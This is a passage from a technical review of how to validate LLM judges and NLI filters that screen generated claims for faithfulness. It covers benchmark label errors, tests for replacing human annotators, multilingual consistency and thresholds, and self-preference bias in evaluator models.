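Reading the rejected sentences is a more direct way to check the labels. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that humans had labeled "faithful" but in which each of the five judges had rejected at least one sentence. They reviewed the sentences that all five had rejected, in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

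| Benchmark | Share of accepted summaries that met this condition | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

When all five judges reject a sentence that human raters accepted, the judges are usually right. The errors in these sentences include invented details and distorted events. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but according to the article, the manager was six games from winning the title.

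The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers were the paper's authors, and although they couldn't see the judges' verdicts, they labeled only the sentences the judges had rejected, so they must have known which ones those were. Some of the confirmed errors are leftovers from web pages, including three of the four examples from DiverSumm. One of these is a note that a report "will be updated as events warrant".

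The review of single sentences allows a rough estimate of how often people missed errors. All five judges rejected at least one atomic claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had accepted. The reviewers checked ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in four. This suggests that about 6% of the accepted sentences contain an error that all five judges detect, and the corresponding estimate for MSumBench is 5%. Because the reviewers checked only ten sentences from each dataset, the true figures could easily be half or nearly twice these estimates. Including errors that only some of the judges detected would raise them.

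Confirmed errors don't prove that people average over sentences, because an annotator who deliberately forgives one bad sentence in five produces the same label as one who doesn't notice it. Clearer instructions should reduce forgiveness but not inattention, which requires a separate label for every sentence. Zhang and colleagues seem to have inattention in mind, since they attribute the bias to the effort of checking a long text.

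Either kind of error distorts comparisons between filters. A filter that tolerates one bad sentence will agree with lenient labels more often than a filter that follows the conjunctive rule, so it will look better. Developers who set a threshold to match lenient labels will set it too low.

### Second opinions on QAGS-C and SummEval

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked people to reconsider human labels that language models had disputed. The labels came from two sets of news summaries. QAGS-C, part of the QAGS dataset, has 235 summaries, and three annotators labelled every sentence. SummEval has 1,600, which three experts rated from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. A SummEval summary counts as faithful only if all three gave it a 5.

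GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, giving a reason for each verdict and quoting the first unsupported words they found. At least one model disagreed with the dataset label, or with the other model, on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Atasoy and colleagues took the first 100 of the SummEval summaries, and two adjudicators then relabeled these and the 41 from QAGS-C.

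When the two models agreed with each other but not with the dataset, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). With the new labels for all disputed cases, Gemini's apparent errors on QAGS-C fell from 29 to nine, raising its accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Both adjudicators co-wrote the paper. They worked independently at first, but they could see the dataset label and both models' reasons and quotations. Reading a confident explanation of why a phrase is unsupported makes it hard to judge the phrase afresh. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority vote among five labels: the dataset's, the two models' and their own two. When both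 models opposed the dataset and the adjudicators were split, the models' label therefore won by three votes to two.

The results depend strongly on whether the models had found a fault or passed the text:

| Verdict that contradicted the dataset or the other model | Upheld on QAGS-C | Upheld on SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models found a fault | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models passed the text | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
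| One model alone found a fault | 7 of 7 | 22 of 27 |
| One model alone passed the text | 0 of 13 | 1 of 10 |

When a model pointed to a fault, the adjudicators nearly always accepted it, even if the dataset label and the other model had both passed the summary. They almost never agreed with a model that was alone in passing a summary. They may have been right each time, since a real error is easy to confirm once someone points it out. But the same pattern would appear if highlighted phrases easily persuaded them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the adjudicators always saw the models' reasons.

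This objection applies less to the cases in which both models passed the text, because the adjudicators saw no highlighted phrase that could persuade them. They still sided with the models in 27 of 40 cases, though they had read the models' reasons for passing the text. On SummEval, a summary is labeled unfaithful if even one expert gives it a 4 out of 5, and an expert might give a 4 for something other than an unsupported statement. So some labels in these datasets are probably too strict, while others are too lenient.

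### Separating filter errors from label errors

When a filter rejects a claim that a person accepted, either the filter or the person's label is wrong. If the filter is wrong, developers should lower its threshold or rewrite its prompt so that it stops discarding good claims. If the label is wrong, changing the filter to match it would let errors into the data.

The evidence so far suggests that when several judges all reject a sentence, it usually contains a real error. Zhang and colleagues found this, but between 11% and 50% of the rejected sentences they reviewed were supported or unclear. A single strict judge probably does worse. None of the studies above can reliably show how often rejections are correct, because the reviewers of the disputed items either saw the models' reasons or knew which sentences the models had rejected.

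A better review would be blind, with raters seeing the source and the claim but not the original label or the filter's verdict. The sample would mix disputed and undisputed claims, so that raters couldn't infer from a claim's inclusion that a model had rejected it. At least three people would label each claim independently, and anyone who rejected it would mark the unsupported words. A guideline written in advance would specify how to treat rounding, overstatement, common knowledge and leftovers from web pages.

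The marked words make the results much easier to interpret. If most raters mark the same phrase the filter flagged, the original label was wrong. If most raters find no fault, the filter was wrong. If they reject the claim but mark different words, the filter may have correctly rejected it for the wrong reason. If the raters are evenly split, there may be no right answer, and developers can discard the claim.

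Checking undisputed claims also reveals errors that the filter and the original annotators share. Atasoy and colleagues assumed the dataset was right whenever both models agreed with it, as they did for 83% of QAGS-C and 85% of SummEval. Any error that both models and the annotators missed stayed in the data, and the models' wrong answers counted as correct.

At the pace of the *MiniCheck* annotators, each rater in such a review could label 100 short claims in under three hours. If the filter were right about half of 100 disputed claims, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the filter is wrong in most of the disputes. To measure how much a model's explanation sways people, developers could show it to the raters for a random half of the claims and compare the labels for the two halves.

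### Can a judge replace an annotator?

Human raters disagree with each other too, so it makes little sense to require that a judge match them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the judge matches a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

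1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare how well the judge and the left-out annotator each match the remaining annotators. With category labels, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
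4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a language-model judge is than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

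Suppose that three people label 100 claims, and the judge and the first person are each compared with the other two. They match the other two equally well on 80 claims, the judge does better on eight, and the person does better on 12. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.88 of the claims, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 0.92. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the judge passes if its share is significantly above the person's minus 0.2, which it is (p < 0.001). With an allowance of 0.1, the same data aren't enough for it to pass (p = 0.09). The choice of ε can thus decide the result, so developers should fix it before they see any scores.

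The larger allowances are too generous for filters, because bad claims are often rare. If three experts agree perfectly on 100 claims, ten of them bad, a judge that accepts everything ties with each expert on the 90 good claims and loses on the ten bad ones. Its share is then 0.9 and each expert's is 1. With the allowance recommended for experts, this useless judge passes the test against all three.

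Something similar happened on real data when Calderon and colleagues tested six models on SummEval's ratings. Only the weakest, a version of Mistral-7B, passed for consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness. Across all four rated qualities, its scores correlated with the experts' at just 0.12. But the experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Some of their lower scores may have been for real errors that the experts had missed, like those in the study by Atasoy and colleagues, but the test penalises a judge for any departure from the experts. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare scores more weight when the labels are this unbalanced. Filter developers could also test the judge on a sample with equal numbers of good and bad claims.

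Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replaced the comparison of shares with a measure that subtracts chance agreement. Their program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It then swaps one of the three for the judge's label and uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Fleiss' kappa, to calculate how much the agreement changes. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the swap raises disagreement by no more than a tenth.

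This version would catch the judge that accepts everything. In the example, alpha is 1 for the three experts alone and falls to about 0.46 when the judge replaces one of them. The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits projects that divide the work among many annotators. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The dataset mattered more than the prompt or the model, so a pass on one task is weak evidence of a pass on another. On SummEval, the alpha for people alone was 0.60, and the test allowed a drop of up to 0.04 from that level. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, but GPT-5.6 Terra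 lowered it to 0.54, a drop of 0.06 that exceeded the limit.

The test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. Agreement on ChaosNLI, a set of NLI pairs that many people have labelled, is only 0.28. Agreement should be higher on short claims with explicit support, but developers need to check this on their own data before they test a judge.

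On image labels with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is strong evidence that the test works when the human labels are good (individual annotators were right 94% of the time). But when annotators overlook the same kind of error, a judge that also overlooks it will pass, and a stricter judge may fail. Developers who want a strict filter should therefore run the test on labels from people who checked each atomic claim separately.

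## How reliability changes with language

A filter that agrees with human raters in English may not do so in German. Chung and colleagues applied one judge and one NLI model to English, Spanish and German claims with the same cutoffs. The yields were similar, but that doesn't show that the cutoffs worked equally well in all three languages. A multilingual filter can fail by giving different verdicts on the same content in different languages, by giving wrong verdicts, or by giving higher scores in one language than in another, so that the same threshold is strict in German and lenient in English.

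A filter can have any of these faults without the others. Suppose it overlooks swapped digits and accepts "Berbice passed to Great Britain in 1841" in all three languages, although the source has 1814. Its verdicts are consistent across the languages, but all of them are wrong. Suppose instead that an NLI model gives good English claims an entailment probability of 0.95 and bad ones 0.50, but gives good German claims 0.85 and bad ones 0.40. It separates good claims from bad perfectly in both languages, but a threshold of 0.9 would keep every good English claim and no German claims.

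### Verdicts on parallel texts

Measuring consistency requires the same content in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used parallel datasets of reading questions, maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogues, covering 25 languages. Five models judged the reference answers in every language, marking them correct or incorrect or scoring them from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu calculated Fleiss' kappa by treating each language as a separate rater.

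The reported average kappa is about 0.3, but the detailed results average somewhat less, at 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, so these figures describe the judges of 2024.

Kappa is also hard to interpret here because every answer was correct, and it tends to be low when rejections are rare. The share of answers that a judge accepts and its kappa together determine how often it gives the same verdict in two languages:

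| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths problems | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

GPT-4o has the study's highest kappa on summaries, but its verdict differs between two languages about one time in five. GPT-3.5 changes its verdict on only one reading answer in 25, but its kappa is 0.14. The Llama result is bad on both measures. These figures don't measure whether the judges would have caught a wrong answer, because none of the answers they judged were wrong.

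The consistency of judges' verdicts with their English ones varied by language. On the reading questions, the kappa between verdicts in English and in German or Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the maths problems, one model's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002. Fu and Liu conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly make judges more consistent, because Aya-Expanse, a model built for many languages, did no better than the others. But its average kappa for yes/no verdicts was 0.27, the same as Qwen-2.5's, a general model more than twice its size, so the training may well have helped.

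Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote of the three open models. They compare the vote with the least consistent model, which it nearly always beats, but it beats the most consistent one in only two of ten combinations of task and answer format. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades is cheaper and raised kappa on the reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

### Learning from disagreement

A judge that contradicts itself across languages must be wrong in at least one of them, so disagreement is a useful warning. SEMJ, the method in *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), uses it to make the judge reconsider. The judge translates an item into several languages and judges each version separately, giving a reason each time. If too few pairs of versions get the same verdict, the program adds all the verdicts and reasons to the prompt and the judge tries again, for up to three rounds. The main tests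 used four versions and required more than 80% of pairs to agree. A single dissenting verdict lowers that share to 50%, so in practice all four verdicts had to match.

Fu and Lu paired each question at random with a right or a wrong answer, so guessing gives about 50%. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
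| Qwen-2.5 7B | Resolving pronouns | 67.0% | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.9% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Cause and effect | 82.8% | 85.4% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | Story endings | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Cause and effect | 85.5% | 88.6% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Story endings | 92.5% | 95.2% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

SEMJ improved both measures for every model, but of the six tasks Fu and Lu tested with Qwen, reading comprehension gained the least, and it is the task most like checking a claim against its source. Some of the improvement comes from judging more than once, since Qwen's accuracy on pronouns rose from 67.0% to 68.8% when it reviewed its verdicts in only one language. SEMJ needs a translation and a verdict for each language, and more verdicts in every further round. This would take a lot of compute for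 millions of claims, so SEMJ makes more sense for claims near the threshold.

The kappa values can't measure ordinary agreement between verdicts. If GPT-4.1 is right about 94.6% of the story endings, its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of them. With equal numbers of right and wrong endings, kappa would then be at least 0.78, not 0.29. The figures would fit if Fu and Lu had calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right or wrong. In that case, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in two languages about 93% of the time before the procedure and 96% after it, which is far more consistent than a kappa of 0.29 suggests.

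Fu and Lu also found a case in which a judge became more consistent but less accurate. Qwen's accuracy peaked after three rounds, while its consistency kept rising in later rounds as it began changing correct verdicts to make them agree.

### How often researchers check the language they use

Unlike consistency, accuracy can't be measured without human labels, and many researchers never measure it in the languages they work on. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, up to November 2025. A keyword search found 650 papers on LLM judges. Only 49 had a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" in the title or abstract, and 33 of those used a judge to evaluate text.

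Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one of the languages it was used for. Two tested only the judge's consistency, and eight did neither. Fewer than 23 must have checked every language. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where there was the least reason for doubt. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as judges, so a weakness of that family in some language would affect all ten.

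The survey makes four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in each language.
- Have people evaluate at least a small part of the data, and document who they are and how well they know the language.
- Use an established metric in place of a judge if it works equally well, or alongside the judge if it doesn't.
- Treat cultural knowledge and specialist subjects as separate problems from language.

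The third recommendation is hard to follow without reference texts, because most established metrics need them. An NLI model is the obvious alternative for claims with a source, but its accuracy also varies by language, so it needs the same validation.

The survey could have missed papers that name a language, such as Hindi, without calling it low-resource, but the pattern is clear enough that developers shouldn't take a judge's use in earlier papers as evidence that it works in their language.

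### Generated claims in four languages

Native speakers have checked filtered claims in at least one project similar to Chung and colleagues'. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 model to write claims in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi from OECD statistics. A typical claim gives a country's rank on some measure or a change over several years. The same Qwen3 model and Llama 3.3 70B then compared each claim with the data, and the researchers kept only the claims that both models judged true, about 84% of the total.

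One native speaker per language rated a random sample of the kept claims as good or bad:

| Language | Claims rated | Rated good | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 143 | 87% | 80–91% |
| Chinese | 66 | 91% | 82–96% |
| Spanish | 59 | 88% | 77–94% |
| Hindi | 49 | 66% | 52–78% |

Much of the gap between the Hindi and English figures comes from one phrase. The annotator marked down 13% of the Hindi claims only for how they used "among OECD countries", which Devasier and colleagues later decided was acceptable. Counting those claims as good raises the Hindi figure to 79%, with an interval of roughly 66% to 88%. The remaining difference from English could be due to chance.

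The Hindi result could also be due to the annotator. With only one annotator per language, nobody can tell whether the Hindi claims were worse or the Hindi annotator was stricter, though the argument over the phrase suggests the annotator was at least somewhat strict. Two annotators per language would have helped, as would a set of English claims that all four annotators rated.

These percentages estimate the filter's purity in each language, not its error rates. Devasier and colleagues didn't have people rate the rejected claims, and their published counts of the judges' verdicts combine all four languages. A purity of 79% in Hindi could mean that the judges were more lenient in Hindi or that the generator wrote more bad Hindi claims. The two judges also checked only whether the data supported a claim, whereas the annotators could reject it for clumsy wording. Wording errors that no filter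 checked for still end up in the dataset, but they aren't evidence of a bad judge.

### What one threshold means

Even a judge that ranks texts well can be stricter in one language than in another. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested current judges on short texts that nine models had written from lists of facts. The texts were in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language related to Czech with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. Four annotators rated 540 texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and fluency, and the researchers used these ratings to tune the prompt. The annotators then rated another 108 texts as a fresh test.

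Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the annotators on faithfulness. Its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.78 on the first sample and 0.76 on the second. Kimi K3, a cheaper model, reached 0.71 on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview fell from 0.56 to 0.35, probably because Kochelka and colleagues had tuned the prompt on its verdicts and overfitted it to the first sample. A judge prompt therefore needs to be tested on a second labelled sample, as any trained model does.

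Kimi's fluency scores averaged 0.50 points below the annotators', and DeepSeek's averaged 0.72 below. These gaps vary by language, so a cutoff of 4 out of 5 would discard different shares of equally fluent Czech and English texts, and lowering the cutoff by the same amount for every language would not correct this. Kochelka and colleagues therefore advise caution about small differences in fluency between languages.

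The direction of the bias can change too. Kimi's faithfulness scores were 0.16 to 0.35 points higher than the annotators', depending on whether the listed facts were true, altered or invented. In a study of nine languages described in the 2026 survey, Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored too high when human opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. No single correction will therefore work for every judge, quality and language.

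A low faithfulness score for an Upper Sorbian text can mean that its facts are wrong or that it is in the wrong language, because the prompt tells the judge to give a 1 to any text in the wrong language, even if every fact is right. Kimi classified 36% of the Upper Sorbian texts as being in the wrong language or copying the format of the input, compared with 0.1% of the English ones. Kimi and DeepSeek often disagreed about these faults. One judge gave a 5 and the other a 1 to about 10% of the Upper Sorbian texts, but to less than 1% of texts in other languages. A separate language check would let the faithfulness score measure only faithfulness.

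Comparing kappas between languages can also be misleading. Kimi and DeepSeek agreed on the faithfulness score for 88% of the English texts and only 77% of the Upper Sorbian ones. Yet their weighted kappa was lower in English (0.47) than in Upper Sorbian (0.71), because nearly all the English texts scored 5.

The annotators were native or near-native speakers of Czech and Slovak who did not speak Upper Sorbian and relied on its similarity to their own languages. That is probably good enough for checking facts but doubtful for assessing fluency. The problem is common because the languages in which language-model judges most need checking have the fewest available annotators.

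### Training judges for several languages

One remedy is to train a judge without human labels, which *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) does with a method called STEMF. A model summarises a how-to article, rewrites the article to contradict the original, and summarises the rewritten version. Sentences from the first summary count as faithful to the original article and sentences from the second as unfaithful. The model then judges each sentence and explains its verdict. It trains on the explanations that lead to the expected verdict, and the process repeats.

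The table gives balanced accuracy on MEMERAG, a set of answers that language models wrote from Wikipedia articles and that people labelled for faithfulness. Both STEMF judges were trained only on English articles.

| Judge | English | French | German | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 69.6% | 63.5% | 57.9% | 61.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B with STEMF | 77.8% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
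| Gemma-2 9B | 76.3% | 72.1% | 67.9% | 73.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B with STEMF | 78.4% | 74.3% | 70.6% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.1% | 66.1% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 79.6% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

The small judges improved most in Hindi, where they had been weak, even though their training data included no Hindi. Across five starting models, training on English alone raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points, compared with 6.2 for mixtures of languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. Training on Hindi probably helped less because these models write worse summaries and explanations in Hindi, so they learn from worse data. Alfano and colleagues found that including a language in the training helped with that language only if the starting model was already good at it.

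German remained the weakest language for both trained judges, even though there is far more German text online than Hindi. The questions and answers in MEMERAG differ from language to language, so the German ones may be harder, and the table is better for comparing judges within a language than for comparing languages. Arabic was the only language in which STEMF did not clearly help both models. On mFACE, a set of labelled news summaries, it raised Qwen's accuracy in Arabic from 64.2% to 72.7% but slightly lowered Gemma's.

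Translating everything into English first is a simpler remedy, and it worked best in the XNLI tests of 2018. With newer models, it lowered the accuracy of three out of four judges in German, French and Spanish, by up to 5.4 points, but raised the accuracy of all four in Hindi, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. So translation still makes sense for languages that a judge handles poorly, but for German or Spanish claims it mainly adds translation errors.

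STEMF may also suit fact-checking data better than most two-label checkers. Its prompt has separate categories for information missing from the source and for wrong details, and these categories roughly match undecided and contradicted claims. But Alfano and colleagues tested only whether the judges detected an error, not whether they chose the right category.

### Small scorers and a misleading error measure

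*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniScore, a cheaper alternative to large language-model judges. The OmniScore models have fewer than a billion parameters and rate a text from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They were trained on about 564,000 ratings by GPT-4.1 in 107 languages, including any mistakes in those ratings. The largest of the main versions rates 1,000 texts in about three seconds for three cents, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite takes over five minutes and costs 35 cents.

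Alam and colleagues tested the models on 8,617 texts that two people each had rated. These are the average distances from the human ratings, in points:

| Language | Best OmniScore model | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Assamese | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Bengali | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Nepali | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| All texts | 0.78 | 0.92 |

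A low average error on mostly good texts doesn't show that a scorer can find the bad ones. Alam and colleagues conclude that the small models are more reliable than the large ones, but most of the texts were good. The human ratings in the paper's tables average 4.33, so a scorer that gave every text a 5 would be off by only 0.67 points on average and would beat all 18 models they tested, but it would be useless as a filter. (The text of the paper gives lower averages, about 4.1 overall, which would put the constant scorer off by 0.88, still better than Gemini.)

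The best OmniScore model seems more accurate in Hindi than in English, but this could be because the Hindi texts had ratings closer to the score it usually gives. Developers who want to use OmniScore as a filter should measure what share of good texts and what share of bad texts it passes in each language. Running OmniScore costs three cents per 1,000 texts, so nearly all the cost of this test would come from the human labels.

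### Testing with deliberately damaged text

Where human labels are too expensive, developers can make bad texts on purpose. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had language models damage reference answers at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts. They ranked several metrics by how well their scores tracked the damage, ranked them again by agreement with human ratings, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

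For questions in Czech and Slovak, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.96, depending on the prompt and the model that did the damage. For translation into Hausa, Zulu and Icelandic, it was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. This may be partly because the models write these three languages badly, which Eigler and colleagues list as a limitation. But the correlation was just as low for translation from English into Czech, so the task matters at least as much as the language.

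The correlation for translation from Czech into Ukrainian reached 0.95, partly because the standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore failed on both the damaged texts and the real translations, which made the two rankings agree. A similar fault could make a filter reject every claim written in a particular script, and a few dozen test claims would be enough to reveal it.

Eigler and colleagues tested metrics that compare a text with a reference, but the same idea applies to reference-free filters. Developers could translate 100 claims that the source supports into each language, have a speaker of that language check the translations, and then have a language model change each claim so that the source contradicts it. The share of supported claims that pass at the planned threshold is an estimate of *s* for that language, and the share of contradicted claims that pass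 is an estimate of *f*. Because the claims are translations of each other, the test also measures consistency across languages.

The estimate of *f* will probably be too optimistic, because planted errors tend to be easier to detect than a generator's own mistakes. If the language model planting the errors writes poor Hindi, its clumsy sentences may make them easier still to spot. If a filter misses many planted errors in Hindi, developers can be fairly sure that it is too lenient in that language. Even if it catches them all, developers still need a Hindi speaker to read a sample of the text it keeps.

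## Filters that resemble the generator

A language model that writes clumsy Hindi may also fail to notice clumsy Hindi when it acts as a judge. The same can happen with facts and logic in any language, especially if one model, or two similar ones, both write the claims and filter them. Deutsch and colleagues argue that every reference-free score has a version of this problem:

1. A reference-free score depends only on the source and the text.
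2. For any source, some text therefore gets the highest score.
3. Searching for that text is a way of generating text. Translation models do much the same when they score possible translations of a sentence and search for one with a high score.
4. Scoring a system's output therefore amounts to comparing the system with another generator.

Reference-based scores also have a best text, the reference, but a generator can't search for it without access to the reference. The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The fourth is a problem only if the score makes mistakes, so the argument depends on how real scores behave. A perfect score would also have a best text, but it could still be used to compare systems.

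### Three scores put to the test

Deutsch and colleagues tested three scores. Prism-src is the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to a translation. COMET-QE predicts human ratings of translations. QuestEval generates questions from a source text and its summary, then checks whether the answers from both texts match.

Prism-src, COMET-QE and QuestEval were all easy to optimise without references. Translations written by Prism-src's own model got the highest Prism-src scores in every language pair but only average scores from BLEURT, which compares translations with human ones. One German sentence describes a man with "einen mächtigen Kater", and "Kater" can mean a hangover or a tomcat. The optimised translation, in which he has "one powerful cat", gets a Prism-src score of −0.4, better than the −1.6 for the human translation, in which he has a hangover. For COMET-QE,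 picking the best-scoring of several candidates gave a German-English score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best contest entry. Summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst in one dataset according to ROUGE. There were no human ratings of the optimised texts, so these comparisons rely on automatic scores that have flaws of their own.

To test whether the scores favour similar models, Deutsch and colleagues used the optimised texts as stand-in references. On average, a system's similarity to these texts had a correlation of 0.95 with its Prism-src score and 0.92 with its COMET-QE score. This is weak evidence of bias, because good metrics could give the same result if the optimised translations are decent. Better systems would then both resemble those translations more and score higher. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src overrates the systems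 most similar to it. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did not distort those rankings. Ito and colleagues cite the Agrawal study as suggesting that a translation model can correctly rank models better than itself.

Reference-free scores can penalise better text. Prism-src scored all but one of the German-English systems above the human translations. QuestEval scored nearly all summarisation systems above the human summaries, but that is less surprising, since human summaries can be unfaithful too. COMET-QE had a milder bias against human text, probably because it was trained on human ratings.

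### From ranking systems to discarding claims

Deutsch and colleagues object to measuring progress with these scores, but they accept that people need to check faithfulness without references. They also approve of flagging translations with serious errors, which is close to filtering.

A filter only has to score good claims above a threshold and bad ones below it; it doesn't have to find the best text or rank the good ones correctly. In a test of support, the source sentence and countless paraphrases of it should all get top scores, so it doesn't matter which is best. But the same faults can still appear in a filter. A program that retries until something passes is optimising against the filter. Similarity between filter and generator can cause false accepts, and a bias against unusual wording causes false rejects.

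Checking can also be easier than writing, though this depends on the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, compared 11 models as writers and judges of answers to maths, knowledge and coding questions. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.71 to 0.90, so models that were bad at answering were mostly bad at judging too. When Qwen2.5-72B got a maths question wrong and another model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. These judges were given no source and probably repeated their original mistakes. A judge that is given the treaty sentence can check the text against it, so it needs much less knowledge of Berbice.

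Training on human labels gives a filter information that the generator may lack. NLI models like Laurer's have this advantage because their training labels come mostly from human annotators. OmniScore, which was trained on GPT-4.1's ratings, has much less of it.

### Do judges favour their own text?

The best-known early evidence of self-preference comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with those by the other models and by people, and found that the models favoured their own. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries made them favour those summaries more, which suggests that recognition causes the preference.

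Such tests can mistake ordinary errors for self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse of two. They then replaced it with another model's worse answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose that one, it is a poor judge of the question but has no preference for itself. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this correction. These are some of the results:

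| Judge | Task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Gemma-2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The study in the last row repeated part of the 2024 study and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that GPT-4 was less likely to choose a bad summary if GPT-4 had written it. However, the labels treated as correct came from GPT-5, not from people.

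Both columns matter to developers of filters, because a bad claim does the same damage whether the judge passed it out of self-preference or because it failed to recognize the error. Qwen2.5-72B chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Replacing the judge with another of similar ability could fix self-preference, but perhaps not the failure to recognize errors.

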